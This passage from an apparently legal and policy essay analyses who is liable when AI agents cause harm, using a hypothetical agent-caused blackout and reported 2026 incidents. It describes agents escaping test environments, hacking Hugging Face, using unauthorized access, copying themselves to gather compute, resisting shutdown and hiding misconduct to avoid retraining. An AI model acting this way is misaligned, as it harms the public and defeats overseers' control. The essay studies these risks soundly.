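Most of these arguments for the defense depend on the defendant not having expected the agent's behavior, which is getting harder to claim. On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents from several developers, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It argues that the companies know their systems don't consistently act as intended and that no reliable method of controlling them exists.

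This argument applies more strongly to future harm than to the attack on Hugging Face. Courts judge a company by what it could foresee when it acted, and most of these incidents became public after July. OpenAI could fairly call the attack "unprecedented" when it announced it, but it also said then that it expected such incidents to become more common. Any developer that ran a similar test in August had notice of the danger, as did a company about to put an agent in charge of electricity.

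A developer's private records can show that it had notice earlier than the public did. The 80 losses of control that California describes would be important evidence if OpenAI knew of many of them before July. If each one had a 1% chance of leading to serious harm outside the company, the chance that at least one would do so was about 55%, so a company that considered each event harmless by itself would have misjudged the total risk. However, the complaint's introduction gives no dates for them, and most may have been trivial.

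The kind of harm the incidents make foreseeable also matters. They show that agents sometimes leave the environment they are supposed to work in, use access nobody gave them and go to great lengths to complete a task. None of the incidents killed anyone, and in most of them the agent was still pursuing some version of its assigned task. An agent that gathered computing power for itself would be going further, and a developer could truthfully say in 2027 that nothing in the record had given it reason to expect that aim.

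That would not excuse much in the blackout. Dozens of public incidents now give a deployer reason to install a cap, whatever aim its agent turns out to have. The developer only has to expect that training can produce unwanted tendencies to see the need for better tests. The excuse still works for harm that no known precaution would have prevented, such as harm by an agent whose aim stayed hidden through every available test and that then got past a well-designed cap.

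The four groups also quote the companies' own predictions. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the insurance industry might be able to cover. A company that has written this would find it hard to argue in court that mass harm was unimaginable. But such a warning is too general to give much guidance on what the company should have done differently, and a court can't find a company careless merely because it described a risk to investors.

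Relying on companies' disclosures in this way may also discourage companies from making them. LASST drew much of its account from OpenAI's August technical report, and a company that publishes less gives plaintiffs less to quote. American courts generally don't let a tenant who falls on a broken stair use the landlord's later repair as proof of negligence, because otherwise landlords might leave stairs broken. Legislators could protect voluntary incident reports in the same way, but victims would then lose some of their best evidence of what a company knew. A duty to report every serious loss of control would avoid that trade-off, provided the penalty for hiding an incident was worse than the lawsuit that might follow from reporting it.

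## Whether the agent itself can be held responsible

In variant D, the agent copied itself and blacked out a region to keep the copies running. No person chose that aim, so one might hold the agent itself responsible. That could mean that it deserves blame, that the law should treat it as a person, or that penalties would change what it does. Older cases show that each of these claims can be true when the others are false.

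| Case | Deserves blame? | Legal person? | Do penalties change its behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog that bites visitors | No | No | Yes |
| A river that a legislature has made a legal person | No | Yes | No |
| An enslaved Roman who commits a murder | Yes | No | Yes |
| A dying murderer who no longer fears anything | Yes | Yes | No |

Evidence for one claim is therefore weak support for another. For example, evidence that agents avoid penalties does not show that they deserve to be penalized, and a law that lets victims sue an agent does not by itself give the agent a reason to be careful.

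### What deserving blame would require

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines moral agency as the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for one's conduct. Moral status concerns whether others can harm or wrong someone. A baby has moral status but is not a moral agent, so evidence that an AI system could suffer would not show that it can be held responsible.

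*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps in the debate about AI. One holds that a system could be a moral agent if its internal organization were complex enough to support reasoning and judgments about right and wrong. The other holds that current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness, moral understanding, or the ability to act for reasons rather than merely in accordance with them. For example, a parrot that squawks "stop" at a red light gives correct advice, but it doesn't do so to prevent a collision.

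Responsiveness to reasons is probably the easiest of these to test. Researchers could run the blackout agent many times on a simulated grid and tell it in half the runs that a hospital depends on a certain circuit. The agent would be responding to the fact about the hospital if it spared the circuit in those runs even when they reworded the message, but not if the wording affected its choice as much as the hospital did. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* counts current language models' failures on moral questions as evidence against robust moral competence, even though their answers can look appropriate and persuasive.

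The attack on Hugging Face complicates this, because some of the agents called their own conduct unethical and carried on. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, would deny that this makes them moral agents. He argues that a model's words have only the meaning people give them, and that the model is not committed to what it says. He also argues that random selection is not choice. A model usually picks each word at random, with some words more likely than others, so the same agent, started twice from the same point, might black out the region in one run and leave it alone in the other.

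He is right about the lottery, but a developer can switch it off, so the agent's choices were never likely to be found there. His point about commitment is harder to answer. A person who promises to respect a limit is still bound by the promise next week. An agent can keep a plan in its memory files and follow it for weeks, which looks a little like commitment, but the deployer could rewrite the files overnight and the agent might follow the new plan just as closely.

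Some people think blame also requires feelings such as guilt. Krook compares AI agents to psychopaths, who may promise to learn their lesson and then do the same thing again. But courts convict psychopaths, and philosophers disagree about whether they deserve it, so a lack of guilty feelings does not settle whether an agent can be blamed. Leibo and colleagues object that the mere possibility of consciousness is enough to start a debate about AI rights, while skeptics about AI responsibility demand impossible proof of it. One reason to treat rights and responsibility differently is that wrongly protecting a machine wastes some effort, whereas wrongly blaming one may let a careless company escape responsibility.

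Nobody has yet shown that current agents deserve blame. Even if someone did, that would not excuse the developer or the deployer.

### The corporate analogy

A company has no conscience, but it can own property, sign contracts, lose lawsuits and plead guilty to manslaughter, as PG&E did. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposed three models for crimes involving AI. In the first, a person commits the crime through the AI system, as someone might through an innocent human. In the second, a person is liable for a crime that was a natural and probable consequence of using the system. In the third, the system itself is guilty. According to *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019), Hallevy saw no substantive legal difference between holding a company criminally liable and holding an AI system criminally liable.

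Where American law has addressed personhood for AI, it has rejected it. Mukherjee and Chang cite statutes in Idaho and Utah that forbid granting it.

The analogy also leaves out the people inside a company. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. She writes that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons, including companies and Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. PG&E's chief executive entered the company's guilty pleas, and its managers could order better maintenance of its power lines. An AI agent that became a legal person might have no human officeholder.

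### Agents without owners

Leibo and colleagues take a "pragmatic" view that avoids the question of what an AI system really is. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an agent could owe damages without having the right to vote. They would apply this mainly to agents with no identifiable owner, such as one still running after the person who set it up has died.

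One proposal for holding an agent itself responsible is modeled on maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can seize the ship itself and sell it if nobody contests the claim. Alexander and colleagues reply that such cases do not make the ship a person. American courts have heard cases against 422 casks of wine and a batch of powders for drunkenness, and each case was meant to settle what should happen to the goods, whoever owned them. If that is right, a court could seize an ownerless agent's money without making the agent a person.

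Seizing an agent that had no money would recover little, since nobody would pay much for software that had just caused a regional blackout. Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance, modeled on the fund that a Roman master let a slave manage. They add that a court could revoke an agent's registration, and with it the right to do business. A $50 million bond would be useful after most accidents, but it would cover only 0.25% of the losses from the blackout.

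A bond of that size could even leave victims worse off if the agent's personhood shielded the humans behind it. The deployer has $1 billion, but if the agent were a separate person with limited liability, the deployer could collect the profits each month, keep only $50 million in the agent's account and tell the victims to sue the agent. AB 316 still lets defendants argue that other people and companies were at fault, so if a legislature made the agent a person, the deployer could try to blame it too. If a court applied several liability in the $4 billion version of the blackout and assigned half the fault to the agent, the victims could collect only $50 million of the agent's $2 billion share.

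Leibo and colleagues could answer that an agent without an owner has nobody to shield from liability. They also point out that owners may already escape liability by arguing that they did not control or foresee what their agents did. But if only ownerless agents get limited liability, deployers have a good reason to make themselves hard to find. Personhood would be safer if it let victims sue the agent too and kept every existing claim against humans.

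### Abbott and Sarch on punishing AI

In 2015, Swiss police seized an AI system called the Random Darknet Shopper. Artists had given it $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online marketplace, and it had bought ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, which a gallery exhibited. The police later returned everything except the ecstasy.

Abbott and Sarch begin with this case but think most AI crimes are easy to trace to a person. If someone builds a system to steal financial data and a programming error makes it shut down an electrical grid, its creator may still be guilty. They are more interested in what they call Hard AI Crimes, in which a machine does something that would be criminal for a human and no identifiable person is culpable. In their example, two expert programmers write code for a self-driving car, and the two pieces interact in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen, making the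 car deliberately hit people in striped shirts. Variant D is a Hard AI Crime if everyone took reasonable care.

They judge punishment by three tests. It must do some good, it must not be unjust, and no better alternative may be available.

On the first test, they accept that convicting one AI system would probably not deter others, because developers do not design such systems to respond to criminal law. But a conviction could still deter people. If a court ordered the blackout agent's destruction, the deployer would lose a source of income, and other companies might take more care. A conviction might also give victims some satisfaction, which would help narrow the retribution gap.

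The test of justice is harder to meet, because criminal law is supposed to punish only those capable of guilt. Abbott and Sarch argue that the law could build a legal notion of guilt for AI, since it already finds companies guilty by attributing employees' states of mind to them, and sometimes convicts without requiring a guilty mind. They do not claim that AI systems are morally responsible.

"Punishing Artificial Intelligence", by Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, argues against punishing AI because modest changes to the criminal law for humans, perhaps with broader civil liability, would bring much the same benefits. It lists drawbacks of punishing AI that include conceptual confusion, harm to innocent people connected with the system, and "rights creep", in which a defendant that can commit crimes begins to acquire rights. The conclusion seems right for the deterrence the paper describes. If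 the aim is to make the deployer lose money, a court can order the deployer to pay without prosecuting its software.

### Penalties for something that can be copied

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think that penalties can deter the agents too, even if the agents aren't conscious. Agents already change their plans when a tool fails or a method turns out to be slow, and a fine is another cost to plan around. They ask readers to imagine a law that holds only Walmart liable when one of its employees goes on a murderous rampage. Walmart may know nothing about the plan, while the employee can prevent the murders by not committing them. An AI agent's owner may likewise not know what the agent is planning.

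However, an agent that owns nothing has nothing to lose. Leibo and colleagues summarize a 2024 argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that property rights would change this. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and an AI system with conflicting goals as players in a game. If people can delete the system at any time and it can't keep anything it earns, it gains nothing by holding back, and people who fear it have reason to strike first. If it could own property and make contracts, both sides could profit from trade and would lose those profits if either attacked.

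Suppose the agent in variant D lawfully owned $10 million of computing power and could get another $2 million by switching off the region's loads, with a 50% chance of being caught and losing everything. Switching them off would leave it with $6 million on average, so an agent that pursued as much computing power as possible would leave the loads alone. An agent that owned only $1 million would switch them off, because it would end up with $1.5 million on average. If the chance of being caught fell to 10%, only an agent with more than $18 million would leave the loads alone.

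In this calculation, the agent compares only its own gains and losses, which don't include the 400 deaths. A fairly small stake might therefore prevent an enormous harm, even though it would compensate almost none of the victims. But the stake also makes the agent more powerful if the deterrent fails, and it seems unwise to give more computing power to a system that already gathers it.

An agent could also weaken a penalty by copying itself. If the agent had first moved $9 million to an untraceable copy, it would have only $1 million at risk and would go ahead. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If both are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty did. To deter the agent, a penalty therefore has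 to reach everything that shares its goal.

When an AI agent causes harm, it is hard to know what to punish. Krook observes that if a court bans one instance of an agent, its user can open a new chat window, but a ban on the whole model would also punish instances that did nothing wrong. Deletion raises the same problem. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this promise will not prevent such behavior if the goals behind it belong to a single conversation or a group of agents rather than to the weights.

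One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. It could act only by using a secure digital certificate, and it would hold the money and computing power that its agents need. The agents in charge would have reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. Each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent, which a fine could influence. Victims could also sue a human owner who could reasonably have prevented the harm. The weakness is that bad A-corps would go bankrupt only after they failed, which would be too late to prevent a regional blackout that killed 400 people.

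A developer can also retrain an agent, which no prison can do to a person. If this works, it is more like repairing a car's brakes than punishing its driver. Threatening an agent with retraining could backfire, because an agent that pursues a goal has reason to avoid changes to that goal, and hiding its misconduct may be easier than stopping it.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey the law from the start. Abbott and Sarch also suspect that this would work better than making AI systems respond to convictions, although it is easier with a simple rule, such as stopping at red lights, than with one that has unstated exceptions for emergencies.

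### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) treat AI programs as agents that act for people and create risks but have no intentions of their own. They argue that liability should not depend on the agent's state of mind, because if the law required a guilty mind, people could avoid liability by using AI.

One proposal would change the law in two ways. Where a rule requires intent, the law should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the test should be whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Under this proposal, nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

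The law usually has a good reason to consider what a defendant knew or intended. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the US Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had some awareness that others would find his messages threatening, because people who fear prosecution for an innocent remark may stop speaking. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to AI programs, which have no liberty to protect.

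Their approach would help where hacking law failed after the attack on Hugging Face. A court would ask whether a reasonable company would have restarted the tests on July 7. It would not need to find anyone who meant the agents to break in, or decide whether the agents themselves meant to. In variant B, the court could presume that the agent intended to get around the limit, and then ask why the deployer had no separate cap.

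But the engineers do have liberty to protect. If one of them could be sent to prison for ordinary carelessness because an agent did something that would be a crime if a human had intended it, that engineer would lose a protection that other defendants have. Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation and copyright, where it is most convincing because the usual remedy is money. The proposal also leaves victims with nothing if everyone took reasonable care, unless the law imposes strict liability.

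In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) are more willing to describe an agent's conduct as intentional, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should do so for a particular legal purpose. They too conclude that attributing the conduct to someone serves the practical purpose that personhood is supposed to serve.

### When the agent hires people

An agent can also act through humans. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents offer people paid jobs. One job was to meet a man named David outside a club in Barcelona and hand him a cold Pepsi. Krook imagines an agent using the same arrangement for a terrorist attack, paying different people to buy fertilizer, buy a backpack, rent storage space and get tickets to a big sporting event. Each job is legal, and none of the workers knows about the others.

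In the blackout, the agent might pay one person to photograph a substation, another to deliver a part, and an electrician to bypass a safety device that it says is faulty. In variant A, the doctrine of innocent agency may let a court treat these workers' acts as the user's. In variant D, the agent made the plan, so the workers may be innocent with no guilty person behind them.

A worker who knowingly helps carry out a criminal plan is an ordinary criminal, whoever hired him. In 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who had gone to a royal residence with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. When he had told his AI companion about the idea, the chatbot had called it "very wise". Krook argues that a human who wrote that would probably have been guilty of encouraging him, since English courts require very little encouragement. A court could not convict the chatbot, but it could still hold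 Chail responsible for what he did.

The harder cases involve workers who partly suspect that something is wrong. Krook thinks a policy of not asking questions might count as willful ignorance. An electrician ought to wonder why a stranger wants a safety device bypassed, but a courier has no reason to wonder about a sealed box. Dividing up the work removes a safeguard, because people can refuse only what they recognize as wrong. Many people in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiments were unwilling to cheat on request, but those requests were explicit.

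Krook considers four parties in each of five scenarios and finds clear guilt in only one of the 20 combinations, where a user meant to commit the crime. This count makes the gap in responsibility look larger than it is, because five of the 20 concern the agent and about half depend on what a person knew or intended. Still, if the user has hidden his identity, the workers may be the only people the police can find. Krook warns that this would create a strong incentive to hold them responsible, and he would make them strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Strict liability seems harsh for a courier who earned $30. A duty to ask who is behind an unusual job, and to refuse it if nobody will say, would make the careless electrician liable but not the courier.

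The deployer is easier to find than a hidden user, and it decided whether the agent could spend money and hire people. Under Ayres and Balkin's rule, a deployer would be careless if it let its agent send strangers to a substation without checking who they were, just as a power company would be if it did the same.

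## How missing responsibility weakens deterrence in a vulnerable world

Each time nobody is held responsible for a disaster, users, deployers and developers have less reason to prevent the next one. How much this matters depends on how destructive AI agents and other technologies become, and on how many people would do harm with them if they thought they could get away with it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

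Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and gray ones, which bring both benefits and harms. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

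Bostrom's main example concerns nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept this secret for long, and confiscating all the glass and metal would have been impractical. He expects that nihilists, extortionists and people acting out of revenge or curiosity would have destroyed many cities.

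The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people closely enough to stop practically every serious crime before someone completes it.
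- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- Motivations are diverse. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people, roughly three million times as many as the blackout in this case killed. The blackout is therefore not an example of the hypothesis, but it depends on the same three features, and a more capable agent with access to more dangerous equipment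 could do far more harm.

### How far the hypothesis depends on deterrence

A state that cannot stop most crimes in advance has to rely on threatening penalties afterwards. Bostrom attributes the world's vulnerability only partly to the weakness of these threats. Stronger threats would not deter members of the apocalyptic residual, who by definition ignore penalties. He writes that for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence would be inadequate "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught".

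Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. That would be more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, and if each of them could destroy a city, improving the law of responsibility would not save civilization. His remedies are a large increase in preventive policing and much stronger global governance.

His hypothesis covers four types of vulnerability, however, and deterrence is more useful against some than others.

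| Type | Bostrom's example | Source of the danger | What deterrence could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Restrain those who want to profit or stay free, but not the residual |
| 2a | A safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Work well if the victim can strike back and knows whom to strike |
| 2b | A much worse form of global warming | Very many people each gain a little by doing slight damage | Work well, since authorities can penalize polluters later and a few can escape |
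| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | A technology carries a risk nobody knows about | Little, beyond making people check more carefully |

AI agents could contribute to several of these. The user in variant A, who wants a blackout, fits the easy nukes case. A million users like the one in variant B would be closer to the polluters, since each saves a little money by letting an agent push against the limits of the grid. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1% of income might be enough to tempt half the world's population into an action that does great damage when everyone takes it. Such people respond to ordinary penalties. In variant D, where the agent pursued an aim nobody gave it, the people involved may have had no idea of the danger, much like Bostrom's physicists.

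Even some of the people who would destroy cities in his first example could be deterred. An extortionist wants money and the freedom to spend it, so a high chance of prison might well deter him. Deterrence fails against someone who wants the destruction itself and does not care what happens to him.

Some invented numbers illustrate how a responsibility gap could increase expected deaths. Suppose 10 million people use agents that can switch loads on a power grid. If one in a million belongs to the residual, 10 users will try to cause a blackout whatever the law is. Suppose another one in 100,000, or 100 people, would like to cause one for money or out of spite, but will act only if they expect to get away with it. If these 100 stop expecting punishment, the number of attackers rises from 10 to 110. If 5% of attacks succeed and each success kills 400 people, expected deaths rise from 200 to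 2,200.

Careless users add to this risk, even though they wish no one harm. Suppose one user in a thousand, or 10,000 people, would ignore a warning in the agent's log if nobody would hold them liable, and each ignored warning has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a blackout. On average, that adds one blackout and 400 deaths.

Increasing the number of attackers from 10 to 110 would raise the risk of civilization being devastated by far less than elevenfold, because 10 may already be enough if a single attacker can do it, and 110 are too few if it takes 10,000. Bostrom does not know how destructive a black ball would be and treats a wide range of possibilities as about equally likely. He estimates that halving the residual would reduce the danger from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%. By the same reasoning, each doubling of the number of attackers would add about that much. An elevenfold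 increase is roughly three and a half doublings, so it would add about 17% to 35%. That is still a serious increase in the risk of losing civilization, but deterrence makes the most difference to disasters the size of the blackout, where deterring each attacker saves lives.

### The probability and the size of a penalty

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats crime as a choice like any other. A person commits an offense if he expects to gain more from it than from anything else he could do with his time and money. Let *Y* be his income if he commits the offense, *f* the punishment expressed in money, *p* the probability of conviction, and *U* the value he places on a given income. The offense is then worth, on average:

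*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

Someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk compares the gain from a crime with the expected penalty, *p* × *f*, where *p* is the chance of conviction and *f* is the severity of the punishment. Suppose a criminal group offers a man $1 million to black out a region with an AI agent, and he considers the likely prison sentence as bad as losing $5 million. He turns the offer down if the chance of conviction is 30%, because the expected penalty is $1.5 million, but accepts if the chance is 10%, because the expected penalty is only $500,000.

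A responsibility gap reduces *p*, and can do so even if the police find the right person. Suppose investigators have a 30% chance of tracing the agent to him. If they do, there is a 50% chance that he lives somewhere a court can reach him, and then a 50% chance that prosecutors can prove he had the required state of mind. Each obstacle may look tolerable by itself, but together they reduce the chance of conviction to 7.5% and the expected penalty to $375,000.

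In theory, a government could make up for this with harsher sentences. At 7.5%, the punishment would have to seem worse to the man than losing about $13.3 million. Harsher sentences are tempting because they seem cheaper than more detectives, judges and juries. Becker thinks this is why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished them severely. Applied to AI, this approach would mean very severe punishment for the few culprits investigators find.

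The evidence suggests that this would work badly. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviews studies of what happens when sentences get longer:

- California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with one such conviction, but the cost of the prison terms probably far exceeded the benefit.
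- Richmond, Virginia, sent gun offenders with a criminal record to federal courts, where sentences were much longer. Researchers found no apparent deterrent effect.
- Young people in Florida face adult courts and harsher punishments from the age of 18, but they committed hardly any fewer offenses once they reached that age.

There is much stronger evidence that raising the chance of being caught deters crime. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force, and street robbery rose sharply. When terror alerts brought more police to the center of Washington, D.C., in 2002 and 2003, crime there fell. In a randomized experiment, doubling patrols in high-crime places reduced calls to the police about crime by 6% to 13%. Durlauf and Nagin find overwhelming evidence that deterrence can work but little evidence that harsher punishment has a strong effect. The National Institute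 of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a bulletin based on Nagin's research, advises lawmakers that the chance of being caught deters crime more than harsher punishment does.

A punishment still has to be unpleasant. In another experiment that Nagin describes, people who owed court-ordered fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent threat of even a short time in jail. The speed of a penalty may matter too. Tyler (2024) ranks it between certainty, which matters most, and severity, which matters least. Nagin is less sure that speed matters, because a person facing prison might prefer to get it over with. But he notes that putting off a fine always saves money, and AI companies usually face this kind of penalty. If a company can earn 7% a year on its money, a $1 billion judgment that arrives after ten years of litigation costs it only about $508 million in today's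 terms.

These studies are about robbery, car theft and gun crime, not AI agents. Nagin concludes that police deter crime mainly by being visible before it happens, and that better investigation afterwards probably does little to increase the risk of arrest. This is discouraging for AI agents, because no police officer is present when someone runs one on his own computer. Fraud in occupied Denmark rose less than robbery did, so crimes committed out of sight may depend less on police presence, though it is unclear what they do depend on.

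Almost all the evidence on the certainty of punishment also concerns the chance of being caught, and little of it covers the later chances of prosecution and conviction. A legal gap that lets a known culprit go free might therefore weaken deterrence less than an inability to identify the culprit. A large developer employs people to estimate its legal risks, so it may behave more like the calculating offender in Becker's model than a teenager who steals cars does. The size of a penalty could therefore matter more to the developer, although it can't lose more than it has.

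### When a developer cannot pay or stays unknown

Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they cannot pay the damages they owe. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that this weakens their incentive to avoid accidents. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid an accident for which he would owe $100,000 than one for which he would owe $30,000, because he would lose everything in both cases.

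In Shavell's model, a company spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. If an accident causes a loss *L*, the best *x* for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*. A company whose assets *A* are smaller than *L* will instead minimize *x* + *p*(*x*) × *A*. It spends too little on care because it has less to lose than its victims do. It may also take up activities it should avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

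Suppose the developer in the blackout case could pay $40 million a year for a monitoring system that reduces the yearly chance of a blackout from 1% to 0.5%. A blackout causes $20 billion in losses, so the system would prevent an expected $100 million in losses a year, well above its price. Under strict liability, the developer's decision to buy it depends on how much the developer itself would save.

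| Developer | Yearly saving to the developer | Buys the system for $40 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay everything, and investigators always identify it | 0.5% × $20 billion = $100 million | Yes |
| Has $5 billion, and investigators always identify it | 0.5% × $5 billion = $25 million | No |
| Can pay everything, but investigators identify it 30% of the time | 0.5% × 30% × $20 billion = $30 million | No |
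| Has $5 billion, and investigators identify it 30% of the time | 0.5% × 30% × $5 billion = $7.5 million | No |

The developer buys the system only if the chance of identification multiplied by the amount it can pay exceeds $8 billion. A company with $5 billion would not buy it even if investigators were certain to identify the company. A company that could pay for the whole blackout would buy it only if the chance of identification were above 40%.

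One developer's refusal adds half a percentage point to the yearly risk of a blackout. If 50 developers each sold a similar agent to a different region, and all made the same calculation and refused, the chance of at least one blackout in a given year would be about 40%, compared with about 22% if they all bought the system.

#### Does a negligence rule solve the problem?

Under a simple negligence rule, buying the system counts as reasonable care, so it removes the developer's entire expected bill, not just half of it. The developer with $5 billion has an expected bill of 1% of that, or $50 million a year, which is more than the system costs. The rich developer that investigators identify 30% of the time has an expected bill of $60 million. Both would buy the system. A developer that has only $5 billion and is identified only 30% of the time would still refuse, because its expected bill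 is $15 million. For this reason, Shavell thinks judgment-proof companies skimp on care less under negligence than under strict liability.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, point out that this leaves out causation, since a careless company owes nothing for an accident that care would not have prevented. The monitoring system prevents only half of all blackouts. If courts could tell which blackouts it would have prevented, a developer without the system would pay only for those. Installing the system would again save the developer only $25 million or $30 million, and it would again decline to do so.

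In practice, a court might do worse than that. Victims usually have to show that carelessness more likely than not caused their loss. If the system would have prevented exactly half of all blackouts, and no one can tell whether it would have prevented this one, the probability is 50%. That falls just short of the standard, so the victims lose every time. The developer would then have no financial reason to buy a system worth $100 million a year to everyone else.

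#### Different effects of poverty and anonymity

Limited assets and a low chance of identification weaken deterrence by similar amounts in the table, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that their effects can differ. Limited assets cap what a developer can pay, while a low chance of identification reduces its expected payment by the same proportion for every loss. Suppose a different precaution left the chance of a blackout at 1% but reduced the loss from $20 billion to $10 billion, for example by restoring power sooner. A developer with $5 billion would save nothing, since either loss would bankrupt it. A rich developer with a 30% chance of identification would save an expected $30 million a year.

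A company that can't pay for a catastrophe has little reason to make it smaller, though it has some reason to make it rarer. Anonymity weakens the incentive to prevent small accidents as well as large ones. A developer with $5 billion can pay for a $100 million accident and will take that risk seriously, but it will take it less seriously if it expects to stay anonymous.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on the most advanced AI, reports that studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) predicts that the problem will be acute among companies selling AI-based legal services, because many of them are young and have little money. These companies are also unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily. Shavell calculates that if someone with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage,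 seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear.

### Deterrence between states

Deterrence between states depends even more on threats of retaliation, because no court can reliably hold a powerful state accountable. Bostrom describes how the United States and the Soviet Union reached a fairly stable balance by the mid-1960s. Each had nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack, particularly on submarines, so neither could hope to strike first and escape destruction. Before then, American war plans had leaned more toward a preemptive strike in a crisis.

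That balance also required each side to know who had attacked it. Both sides could fairly safely assume they would know, because there were only two large arsenals and missiles leave a visible track. An attack by an AI agent may leave no such track, because the agent can work through hijacked computers in several countries. Identifying the model it runs on also reveals little about the attacker, because anyone can download an open-weight model. Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI* mentions that Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to defend itself in July 2026 and learned only later that the attack had come from OpenAI's agents.

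Suppose an AI agent blacks out a country's capital, and the country's intelligence services put the chance that state X did it at 60%, state Y at 30%, and a criminal group at 10%. If the government retaliates against X, it has a 40% chance of punishing the wrong party and perhaps starting a war with it. If the government waits for better evidence, X learns that it can attack without immediate consequences. Worse, state Y may learn that it can attack the capital and let X take the blame.

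Accidents make deterrence harder. Even if the evidence proved that the agent came from X, X's government could say that it had escaped from a test, as OpenAI's agents did. Few people would have believed that before 2026, but now it might be true. Retaliating for an accident as if it were an attack could start a war that nobody wanted, but accepting the excuse would let any attacker use it.

Schneier (2026) writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the same attack by a Chinese company's model "would be an international crisis". For five days, the public did not know who was behind the attack, but the victim was a company and its losses were small. If the agent had cut a region's electricity during a military standoff, five days would have been a long time for two governments to suspect each other.

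States have some advantages over private victims. Their intelligence services can intercept communications and recruit informants, and governments can expel diplomats or impose sanctions without proof beyond reasonable doubt. They can also adjust their response to how sure they are, which is harder for a court that has to convict or acquit. Milder responses are safer when the evidence is weak, but they deter less.

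### Doubts about the hypothesis

In the Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson questions whether small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had yet to see a data series supporting the common claim that guns, germs and hacking let individuals do ever more damage. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than a lone person could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors and remarked that the heavier weapons need big support teams.

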